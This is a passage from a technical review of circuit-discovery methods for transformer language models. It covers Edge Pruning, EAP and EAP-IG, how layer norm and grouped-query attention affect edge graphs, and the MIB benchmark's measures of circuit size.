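With separate masks, destinations can no longer share one residual stream. Suppose source 1 outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and source 2 outputs 5 and 2. Destination A keeps only source 1's clean output, so it reads $3 + 2 = 5$. Destination B keeps only source 2's, so it reads $1 + 5 = 6$. The ordinary stream contains only the total, 8, which isn't enough to work out either input. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore changed the model to keep a list of all earlier outputs, from which each destination builds its own sum. Princeton NLP's *Edge Pruning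 For Circuit Discovery*, the code for the method, adds a node dimension to the array that normally holds the stream, so that each source's output is stored separately.

The list takes far more memory than the stream. By the last layer of GPT-2 small, it holds 157 vectors at each token position instead of one. Bhaskar and colleagues used batches of 32 prompts with 64 tokens each, so the list holds about 247 million numbers per batch, or about one gigabyte at four bytes per number. The corrupted outputs take another gigabyte, and training also stores values for the backward pass.

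It was hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a node mask $z_s$ for each source and used the product $z_s z_{sd}$ to decide whether an edge stays. Closing one node mask removes all of a source's outgoing edges. For a head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, that is 409 edges, which training would otherwise have to remove one by one. The node masks speed up training but don't make any new circuits possible, since closing all 409 edge masks has the same result.

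Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with greater-than, a pronoun task and two versions of IOI. On IOI with many templates, its circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The advantage was smaller on the pronoun task and on IOI with a single template. They also compared KL divergence (lower is better) and running time on one NVIDIA H100 processor, with each method keeping about 3.4% of the edges.

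| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning trains for a fixed number of steps, so its running time hardly depends on dataset size. EAP scores every example, so it is much faster than Edge Pruning on small datasets and slower on very large ones.

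Training starts from random masks, and Bhaskar and colleagues repeated it with 12 random seeds on three tasks. The circuits were about equally faithful but did not contain the same edges. For IOI and greater-than, two circuits typically shared between 50% and 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. An edge's absence from one trained circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

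### CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code that is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. It has 40 layers with 40 heads each. Putting $L = H = 40$ into the formula for split inputs gives

$$E = 120 \times 32{,}020 + (32{,}020 + 1{,}600) + 1{,}641 = 3{,}877{,}661$$

where 32,020 is the sum of the numbers of sources before each layer. This matches the 3.88 million edges that they report in their text. Their table of results gives 3,872,820, which is 4,841 fewer. The graph has exactly 4,841 destinations, so the table probably leaves out the edge from the embedding to each of them. Princeton NLP's code for GPT-2 has an option that prevents the search from removing embedding edges, which would be a reason not to count them.

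The list of outputs is also much longer in this model, with 1,641 vectors of 5,120 numbers at each position. At two bytes per number, this takes about one gigabyte for a single 64-token prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues divided the work among 32 H100 processors, and each run took around 35 hours.

The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One search for a circuit used prompts that gave an instruction, and another used prompts that gave three solved examples. Each circuit was then tested on both kinds of prompt.

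| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.25% |

The two circuits contain about 0.03% and 0.04% of the edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share less than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. But guessing between true and false would give about 50% accuracy, and the shared edges alone perform much worse than either full circuit does on its own prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the circuit, so their work doesn't yet explain how the model evaluates an expression.

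### Gradient scores and masks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often use the two approaches together. Gu and colleagues used EAP to discard low-scoring edges and then ran Edge Pruning on the rest. They tested this only on IOI in GPT-2 small, where it took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The resulting circuit had nearly as high a logit difference (3.42 against 3.48) and kept all four S-inhibition heads. They deliberately kept extra edges in the first step because Edge Pruning can't restore an edge that EAP has removed.

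*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) started edge pruning from EAP-IG scores and got its best results by combining the resulting scores with those from other methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) also reports good results from combining methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects.

EAP and EAP-IG are still standard baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) names them as the two best attribution methods in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, and keeps their scoring rule but replaces the gradient. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also compare against them in *Beyond Patching* (2026), but object that they depend on carefully made pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Their alternative needs only paraphrases of a prompt, and it ranks 168 units of GPT-2 small rather than edges. Each head's unit contains its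 value and output matrices but not its query and key matrices, so the method can identify a name mover head without showing which heads direct its attention.

Some papers still use graphs with fewer nodes. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applied EAP-IG to a graph whose nodes are whole attention and MLP layers, to study how adding a vector to the residual stream changes a model's refusals. Masks can also be learned on nodes instead of edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did this and found circuits much smaller than those found with attribution scores.

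The number of edge masks limits how far the learned approach can scale. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, developed DiscoGP, which trains masks on both edges and individual weights and replaces removed edges with zeros. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to two speech models. They also found that its edge search on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, did not fit on a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

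Wei and colleagues noticed that the trained masks closed most edges from early layers into later queries and keys. So before the search, they removed long-range edges into queries, keys and values, keeping only those from the two most recent layers. For a model with GPT-2 small's layers and heads, their formula gives about 12,400 edges instead of 32,491. Across six speech tasks and two models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 6. When they also cut the long-range edges into MLP layers, accuracy on one task fell from 79% to 8%.

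Accuracy alone doesn't show whether such a graph can represent the mechanism a researcher is looking for. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, previous-token head 2.2 supplies the key of induction head 5.5, three layers later, but the smaller graph has no edge between the two heads.

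## 2021 to 2026: layer norm in the graph

The graphs described so far treat a component's input as a plain sum of earlier outputs, but layer norm rescales that sum before the component uses it. The 2021 equations omit this step, but a program that patches GPT-2 has to include it somewhere in the graph.

### Why outputs add before the norm but not after it

GPT-2 uses standard layer norm. For a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

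$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} x_m, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} (x_m - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use RMSNorm (root mean square norm), which does not subtract the mean and has no $\beta$:

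$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} x_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, $\gamma$ is 1 throughout, and two sources output $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Their sum, $(3, 4)$, has scale $r = \sqrt{(9 + 16)/2} \approx 3.54$, so after RMSNorm the destination reads $(0.85, 1.13)$. If the researcher sets the second source to zero, the sum is $(3, 0)$, the scale falls to 2.12, and the destination reads $(1.41, 0)$. Removing the second source therefore raises the first source's contribution from 0.85 to 1.41, even though the first source's output is unchanged.

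### Folding the learned weights into the next matrix

A researcher can move most of layer norm into the neighbouring weights. If $n = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, and the next step multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, then

$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)\, n + (W\beta + b)$$

The new matrix and bias give the same result without $\gamma$ and $\beta$. *further comments*, a set of notes on TransformerLens, gives equivalent formulas and explains that the library folds the weights this way by default when it loads a trained model.

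Subtracting the mean is also linear, since it only removes the part of the vector that is the same in every dimension. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026), this is equivalent to centring the weights of everything that writes to the stream. Each output then has a mean of zero, and so does their sum. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that layer norm and RMSNorm then both reduce to division by a scale.

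Folding leaves the graph and the effect of every patch unchanged. It matters more when reading the weights, because the product $W_Q W_O^h$ misrepresents the link between two heads if it omits a $\gamma$ that makes some dimensions count more than others. Folding doesn't remove the division by the scale, which no fixed matrix can reproduce.

### The norm inside the destination

One could make each norm a node, with an edge from each source to the norm and another from the norm to each head input. In GPT-2 small, this would reduce the number of edges from 32,491 to 2,485. But all 12 heads in a layer read from the same norm, so a patch on the edge from a source to the norm would reach all of them, and the graph could no longer show which head uses which source.

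ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, AutoCircuit and Edge Pruning therefore put layer norm inside the destination node. Each edge carries the source's unnormalized contribution to the residual stream. The destination sums its incoming edges and then normalizes the total, recomputing the scale on every run. This keeps all 32,491 edges.

The tools' patching rules depend on this order. *How to do patching fast* explains that AutoCircuit's fast patching works because the change in a destination's input equals the change in the source's output. This is true only before the norm. auto_circuit's *Autoencoder transformer*, a version of the library's graph for models with added feature dictionaries, explicitly requires the MLP input from before layer norm. The masks in auto_circuit's *patch wrapper* and in Edge Pruning act on raw source outputs, and EAP and EAP-IG take their gradients at the unnormalized input.

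In a graph with split inputs, TransformerLens normalizes each head's query, key and value inputs separately. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* shows the attention layer receiving these inputs as separate arguments. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so each attention layer has 36 scales at each token position. Patching an edge into one head's query can change the scale of that query's input, but no other scale in that layer. With merged inputs, a head's query, key and value share one scale, so a patch changes it for all three.

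An edge in this graph measures both what the source adds to the destination's input and how it changes the scale of everything else there. In the example, a destination that uses only the first dimension would still respond to the second source, which writes only to the other dimension, so a search could keep the edge between them. The two effects can also oppose each other. When a patch removes a large output, layer norm divides by a smaller scale and the remaining outputs count for more, which may partly compensate for the loss. Researchers call such compensation self-repair.

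The size of the rescaling depends on the replacement value. If the second source's corrupted output is $(0, 3.5)$ rather than zero, the destination reads the first source as 0.92, much closer to the original 0.85. A corrupted output of $(0, -4)$ would reverse the second source's contribution without changing the scale. Values from corrupted prompts are often about as large as the clean ones, so they should usually change the scale less than zeros do.

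### Taking gradients through the norm

Because EAP's gradients pass through each destination's norm, its scores include an estimate of the rescaling. For RMSNorm without $\gamma$, and ignoring $\epsilon$, a small change $\Delta$ in the input $u$ changes the normalized vector by

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta - \frac{u^\top \Delta}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u\right)$$

The second term subtracts the part of the change that points along $u$. Making the vector longer or shorter doesn't change the normalized output, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

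The table applies this to the two sources above, showing how the normalized input $(0.85, 1.13)$ changes when the researcher removes the second source or both sources. For the averaged gradient, the input moves in a straight line from its patched value to its clean value in five steps, as in the earlier EAP-IG example.

| Treatment of the norm | Second source removed | Both sources removed |
|---|---|---|
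| Scale recomputed (the real effect) | (+0.57, −1.13) | (−0.85, −1.13) |
| Gradient at the clean input | (+0.54, −0.41) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient averaged over five steps | (+0.61, −0.98) | (0, 0) |
| Scale frozen | (0, −1.13) | (−0.85, −1.13) |

The gradient at the clean input captures the rescaling of the first source well, but only about a third of the loss of the second. Averaging corrects most of that error, but doesn't help when both sources disappear, because the input then shrinks along its own direction at every step.

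*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes how EAP takes this gradient. Its method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), stores each scale during the forward pass and divides the gradient by it in the backward pass. In the example, this gives the frozen row of the table. GIM does this to keep self-repair through rescaling from distorting the scores. It also makes attention weights more uniform for the backward pass and halves gradients where the model multiplies two activations, so if the resulting circuit improves, the change to the norm may not be the reason. The edges are the same as in EAP, but their scores no longer include effects on the scale. Those effects return if the researcher tests the circuit in an ordinary forward pass, because the norm then recomputes its scale.

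### Freezing the scale

Freezing the scale in the forward pass makes the contributions add up exactly. If $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ is the scale from the unpatched run, then after folding and centring, the normalized input is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}} \sum_s s = \sum_s \frac{s}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the sum runs over the sources. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains, treating the scale as a constant makes layer norm linear without changing the result of the original run. An edge then measures only what its source adds to the input. The number of edges stays the same, and patching one edge no longer changes how the destination reads the others.

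Researchers have long used this step in direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds to the logits through the stream alone. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error it introduces. For a component with output $c$ and a final stream vector $u$, they compared

$$\text{direct effect} = W_U\big(\text{LN}(u) - \text{LN}(u - c)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{attribution} = W_U\,\text{LN}_{\text{frozen}}(c)$$

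on the logit of the correct next token, for every attention head in GPT-2 small and 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

That error is large, but it may affect a circuit search less. Baroni and colleagues removed whole head outputs, which disturbs the scale more than swapping in a corrupted value of similar size would. They also measured a single logit, which can shift more with scale than a logit difference, the type of metric used for IOI. If removing a head made everything in the final stream count for 1% more, a logit of 50 would rise by 0.5, while a logit difference of 3 would rise by only 0.03.

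Some components affect the output only by changing the scale. Suppose that, in the example, the destination is the final norm and the unembedding reads only the first dimension, whose value is the logit difference between two possible answers. With both sources present, the difference is 0.85 and the preferred answer gets 70% of the probability. Without the second source, the difference is 1.41 and the preferred answer gets 80%. The second source makes the model less confident without writing anything the unembedding can read, so its effect is exactly zero when the scale is frozen.

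GPT-2 contains neurons that work this way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a blog post about the same research, describes "entropy neurons", which write in directions that the unembedding discards and so change the length of the stream vector before the final norm. Baroni and colleagues identified three of them in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. They found that replacing the activation of any of these neurons with its mean increased the original model's prediction error but had no effect in a version without layer norm.

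The frozen scale also has to come from the same prompt and token position to reproduce the unpatched output exactly. An average over many prompts does not reproduce it, even though the scale varies little at most positions. When Heimersheim replaced every scale in GPT-2 small with such an average at once, the model broke so badly that fine-tuning could not repair it. One reason to expect trouble is the first token, whose stream vector Baroni and colleagues found reaches a length of about 3,600 in GPT-2 Medium, close to ten times that of other tokens. An average suited to the other positions would give the first token's contents far too much weight.

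### Removing the norm by fine-tuning

A fixed scale can work if the model has time to adapt to it. Heimersheim fine-tuned GPT-2 small while replacing each norm in turn with a linear version:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a constant. In the best run, he proceeded in this order:

1. He replaced the norms before the MLP layers, one layer at a time.
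2. He replaced the norms before the attention layers, first for the queries and keys and then for the values, which were more sensitive.
3. He replaced the final norm.
4. The first token and the end-of-text token had been using a larger constant of their own. He removed these exceptions last.

Removing a norm often made the error jump, but the error then recovered. A run of about 1,000 steps used about 500 million tokens and took around two hours on one A100 GPU.

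The best model without layer norm had a cross-entropy loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.900 on the Pile, a large text dataset, compared with 2.850 for a model fine-tuned in the same way with its norms intact. It scored 29.5% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of choosing how a text continues, compared with 30.0%. Heimersheim estimated that the increase in loss was equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

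Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that keeps the scale similar across token positions, because an earlier version without it worked only for the small model. The table gives the loss on a version of the Pile that excludes texts containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with norms | Fine-tuned without norms |
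|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without norms had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on very few texts. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

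Removing the norms makes every destination's input exactly additive and leaves the number of edges in the graph unchanged. The error of direct logit attribution falls from 49% to 0% because the two formulas are algebraically identical once the final norm is linear.

Removing layer norm did not make attribution patching more accurate, although many researchers had blamed layer norm for its errors. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with real patching on 480 IOI prompts, in GPT-2 small with and without norms. They scored each layer, with positive scores meaning smaller errors without norms, and the average was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082. They concluded that the errors probably come from other non-linear steps, such as the softmax and the MLP layers. They patched the whole residual stream before each layer rather than single edges, so EAP's scores could still behave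 differently, but the result gives little reason to expect that removing the norm alone would improve them.

A circuit found in one of these models also comes from a model that works somewhat differently from GPT-2. The first token's vector is no longer unusually long, and the share of heads that give that token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident, with the entropy of its predictions (lower when a model is more certain) falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

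This overconfidence qualifies Heimersheim's 2024 conclusion that freezing the scale probably hides no important behaviour. He reasoned that a model can learn to do without layer norm with little loss in performance, but such a model may still have used layer norm before, as the original model did with its entropy neurons. A researcher who studies confidence therefore needs the recomputed scale. Freezing the final scale is safer for a task such as IOI, where the question is which name gets the higher logit, because rescaling alone cannot reverse the order of two logits.

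One compromise is to keep only the final norm. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually turned off all the norms except the final one while fine-tuning the four GPT-2 models, and reached losses in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues' models. In such a model, the inputs to heads and MLP layers add up exactly, and only the logits still depend on a recomputed scale. Entropy neurons act through the final norm, so they could still work.

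### Norms on a component's output

Google's Gemma 2 models also normalize each layer's output. The Gemma 2 code in MaxText, a library for training language models, includes an RMSNorm after the MLP layer and another after the attention layer. The norm after an MLP layer causes little difficulty because each MLP layer is a single source. The graph can place the norm inside that source and let its edges carry the normalized output.

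An attention layer contains several sources, and its output norm acts on their sum. With $h$ for the output of each head, the layer adds

$$\gamma \odot \frac{\sum_h h}{r\big(\sum_h h\big)}$$

to the stream. If two heads output $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and $\gamma$ is again 1, the layer adds $(0.85, 1.13)$. If the second head outputs zero, the layer adds $(1.41, 0)$. The first head's contribution to the stream now depends on the second, even before any later component reads it. The factorized graph needs a separate term for each head, and this layer doesn't provide one.

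A tool that ignored the output norm would patch the wrong amount. The code in *Autoencoder transformer* takes each head's output directly from the attention layer, before any output norm. Subtracting the second head's $(0, 4)$ from the stream would change the layer's contribution from $(0.85, 1.13)$ to $(0.85, -2.87)$, which is not what the model would produce without that head.

One remedy is to treat each attention layer as a single source and keep separate query, key and value inputs for each head. Every edge then carries an exact term. In a model with GPT-2 small's layers and heads, the graph would have 5,365 edges instead of 32,491. The circuit could still show which head receives information, but not which head sent it.

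A second option keeps the heads separate and recomputes the norm for each destination. The tool sums the current and corrupted head outputs that the destination should receive, normalizes the result, and adds it to the destination's input. This preserves the edge count and the model's real behaviour, but edges from heads in the same layer affect one another. It also requires more computation, because an input in the twelfth layer needs a separate normalization for each of the 11 attention layers before it.

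The simplest solution is to freeze the output norm's scale at its value in the unpatched run, $r_{\text{clean}}$. Each head then contributes $\gamma \odot h / r_{\text{clean}}$, and these terms add up to the layer's actual output. The example becomes $(0.85, 0)$ plus $(0, 1.13)$, and patching one head does not change the other's term. The edge count is the same as for a model without output norms. However, the graph cannot show the effect a head has by reducing the contributions of other heads in its layer.

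Tools for attribution graphs hold both attention patterns and layer norm denominators fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its circuits with the open-source tool circuit-tracer and treats the denominators of all layer norms as constants. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise freezes the normalization factors in Gemma 3 4B, a later Google model that also has norms on its layers' outputs.

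## 2024 to 2026: graphs for newer and larger transformers

Newer language models also differ from GPT-2 in how their components connect. In some, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so a list of edges copied from GPT-2 would include edges that the model lacks. In others, several heads share their keys and values, so the list would count the same edge several times.

### Attention and MLP layers side by side

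As Chen and colleagues note, later methods adopted the graph of Conmy and colleagues as their standard. That graph assumes GPT-2's order of steps, in which the MLP layer $f_l$ reads the stream after the heads in its own layer have written to it:

$$x^l = x^{l-1} + \sum_{h \in H_l} h(x^{l-1}) + f_l\Big(x^{l-1} + \sum_{h \in H_l} h(x^{l-1})\Big)$$

Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, uses parallel blocks instead. The heads and the MLP layer all read the same vector:

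$$x^l = x^{l-1} + \sum_{h \in H_l} h(x^{l-1}) + f_l(x^{l-1})$$

In a parallel block, attention heads have no edges to the MLP in the same layer. This removes $HL$ edges from the graph of a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so with split inputs, Pythia's graph has 32,347 edges, compared with 32,491 for GPT-2 small.

The difference of 144 edges is small, but it limits how many steps a circuit can contain. The longest chain in GPT-2 small passes through 24 components, a head and then an MLP in each of the 12 layers, while the longest in Pythia-160M passes through 12. In the greater-than task, for example, head 9.1 of GPT-2 small can pass the start year to the MLP in layer 9. In a parallel model, a head in layer 9 could not reach an MLP until layer 10.

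A program that kept GPT-2's list of edges would also give wrong results on Pythia. Suppose an MLP layer receives an input of 5, and an attention head in the same layer outputs 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. Patching the supposed edge by subtraction changes the MLP's input to $5 - 2 + (-1) = 2$, although the 5 never included the head's output. If the answer changes, the search keeps an edge that does not exist. EAP has the same weakness, because its matrix product also scores pairs that have no link between them.

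### Heads that share keys and values

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it need not compute them again. Grouped-query attention saves some of this memory. As Sebastian Raschka's *grouped query attention* explains, the layer keeps all its query heads but has fewer key and value heads, so several query heads read from the same pair. If $r$ query heads share each pair, query head $i$ uses key-value head $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$, and its score between positions $a$ and $b$ is

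$$s^{(i)}_{ab} = \big(W_Q^{(i)} x_a\big)^\top \big(W_K^{(\lfloor i/r \rfloor)} x_b\big)$$

According to Ultralytics' *Grouped Query Attention (GQA)*, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in every layer, so each key-value head serves four query heads. The earlier Llama-3-8B has the same layout.

Each query head still has its own attention pattern and output, so all 32 remain separate sources. For the destinations, the graph can either give each key-value head one key input and one value input, so that a patch reaches all four query heads in the group, or give each query head its own copies of those inputs, so that a patch reaches only that head.

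TransformerLens supports both designs through a setting that "ungroups" the attention layer. With the setting off, the library computes 8 keys and 8 values at each position, then repeats them for the 32 query heads. With it on, the library repeats the weights first, then computes a key and a value for every query head. The setting does not change the model's unpatched output. Code written for GPT-2, where each head has its own three inputs, can keep that layout for Llama only if the setting is on.

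Duplicating inputs lets a search cut edges separately that it would have to keep or cut together if the inputs were shared. Suppose an earlier head writes something that all four query heads in a group read through their common key, and the EAP scores of the four separate edges are −0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0. The shared edge's score is their sum, −0.1, as with merged inputs. A search over the duplicated graph would probably keep the first two edges, while a search over the shared graph might drop the single shared edge.

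However, patching the duplicated graph can put the model in states it can never reach by itself. Patching one copy makes two query heads read different keys from the same key head at the same position. A circuit with an edge into only one copy therefore shows which query head needs the information, but the model cannot send it to that head alone. Editing the key weights to remove the link would change all four query heads. Duplicated inputs are useful for studying what each query head attends to, but studying what the weights compute calls for shared inputs.

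The choice of unit also affects head counts. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Qwen2.5 models, in which six or seven query heads share each key-value head, with three Pythia models, which have no sharing. On IOI, removing a single head eliminated at least 80% of the logit difference in every Qwen2.5 model, while the same loss took two to five removals in the Pythia models. Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention, because removing one key-value head disrupts every query head that uses it. But this disables six or seven query heads at once, so part of the contrast may come from the choice of unit. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer.

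Some newer models also normalize each head's query and key before taking their dot product. TransformerLens does this inside the head, so the normalization adds no nodes or edges to the graph. In these models, a patch that changes only a query's magnitude has almost no effect on attention, whereas in GPT-2 it would sharpen or flatten the attention pattern.

### The count for Llama-3-8B

With $K$ key-value heads in each layer, the $3H$ head inputs in the general edge formula become $H + 2K$, and the other terms stay the same. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 32 query heads in each, so the numbers of sources before each layer add up to $32 + 33 \times 496 = 16{,}400$. The MLP layers receive 17,424 edges and the final residual stream receives 1,057. If every query head has its own key and value inputs, $K$ is in effect 32, and

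$$E = 96 \times 16{,}400 + 17{,}424 + 1{,}057 = 1{,}592{,}881$$

If the heads in a group share those inputs, $K$ is 8, and

$$E = 48 \times 16{,}400 + 17{,}424 + 1{,}057 = 805{,}681$$

| Attention inputs in each layer | Number | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value for each query head | 96 | 1,592,881 |
| Query for each query head, key and value for each group | 48 | 805,681 |
| One merged input for each query head | 32 | 543,281 |
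| One merged input for each group of four | 8 | 149,681 |

The graph with 543,281 edges also needs duplicated keys and values, because a patch to one head's merged input must change that head's key without changing its neighbours' keys. Pythia-6.9B also has 32 layers of 32 heads, but it uses parallel blocks and its heads don't share keys. Its graph has 1,591,857 edges with split inputs.

When a circuit's size is set as a percentage of the graph's edges, the number of edges it contains depends on how the edges are counted. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B and four other models and took the top 2.5% or 5% of edges as the circuit. For Llama-3.1-8B, 2.5% is about 39,800 edges if inputs are duplicated and about 20,100 if they are shared.

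Links also count differently toward that allowance in the two graphs. If all four query heads in a group need a link to their key, the link takes one edge in the shared graph and four in the duplicated graph, where it makes up twice as large a share of the total. If only one query head needs the link, its share in the duplicated graph is half its share in the shared graph.

Kisako and colleagues found that circuits for arithmetic tasks were more similar to one another than to circuits for linguistic tasks. Each model's circuits are compared within a single graph, so the counting problem affects this result less than it affects the circuit sizes. The researchers also repeated the analysis with the smallest circuit that recovered more than 85% of the model's performance, which avoids fixing circuit size as a percentage in advance.

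### Measuring circuit size across models

*MIB* tests circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. As in most earlier graphs, the nodes are typically attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges represent the flow of information between them. Different methods select edges, whole nodes, or single dimensions of a node's output, which *MIB* calls neurons. Comparing methods across several models requires a common measure of circuit size.

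The benchmark converts all of these into edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including part of a node counts as the same part of each edge. If a node $u$ has $d_u$ output dimensions and the circuit includes $n_u$ of them, the circuit's size is

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{n_u}{d_u}$$

divided by the number of possible edges. In GPT-2 small's graph with split inputs, a head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing edges and therefore adds 409 to the size. A quarter of its 768 output dimensions would add about 102. A head in layer 11 has only two outgoing edges, to the last MLP layer and the final residual stream, so it adds 2. By this measure a node's size depends on how many components can read it, even if the two heads do equally complex work.

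This rule makes small circuits of whole nodes almost impossible. *MIB* tests circuits as small as 0.1% of the edges, which is 32 edges in this graph, and heads and MLP layers have so few outgoing edges only in the last layer. The benchmark therefore runs its node methods on single dimensions. Sharing keys and values hardly changes a node's percentage of the edges. A layer-0 head in Llama 3.1 8B has 3,009 outgoing edges with duplicated inputs and 1,521 with shared ones, but both are 0.19% of the total.

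For each method, *MIB* builds circuits of ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% and measures faithfulness $f$ as a ratio of logit differences, where 0 is the model with every component patched and 1 is the full model. It then calculates two areas over the share of edges $k$:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher the better a circuit does the task, even if it outperforms the full model. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far a circuit departs from the full model in either direction, so 0 is the best score. Leaving out components such as negative name movers, which lower the correct answer's logit, can raise CPR but also makes the circuit less like the model. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.70, which means its circuits favoured the correct name far more strongly than the full model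 did.

The table gives CMD on IOI.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Node scores with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Patching every edge of the larger models would have exceeded the benchmark's one-week limit. This method also did poorly on Qwen2.5, possibly because its long running time allowed only a few examples. *MIB* attributes the weak results of the node methods to the many edges each node adds, so their disadvantage comes partly from measuring circuit size in edges.

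Low CMD scores give little information about small circuits. CMD is an area measured over the share of edges on a linear scale, so a method could fail completely at every size up to 1% and add only about 0.01 to its score. Random circuits score about 0.75, the same as a method that recovers nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them. Researchers who want to read a circuit usually need one with a few per cent of the edges or less, so faithfulness at that size is more useful to them.

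### A node for each token position

The graphs counted so far combine all token positions, so keeping an edge keeps it at every position. This is why the graph of Conmy and colleagues could not show the two functions of head 1.4 in the docstring circuit. A graph with separate nodes for each position would contain that head twice, and each copy could keep different edges.

Wang and colleagues separated positions by hand in their IOI circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) added this separation to an automated search. In its graph, an ordinary edge connects a source to a destination at the same position. Only attention moves information between positions, so additional edges connect a head's output at position $t$ to its query at $t$ and to its keys and values at $t$ and all earlier positions.

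EAP's usual formula can't score these attention edges, because it requires the source and the destination to be at the same position. Haklay and colleagues instead replace one query, key or value with its corrupted version and recompute the head's output $z$. The score is

$$(z^* - z)^\top\, \nabla_z M$$

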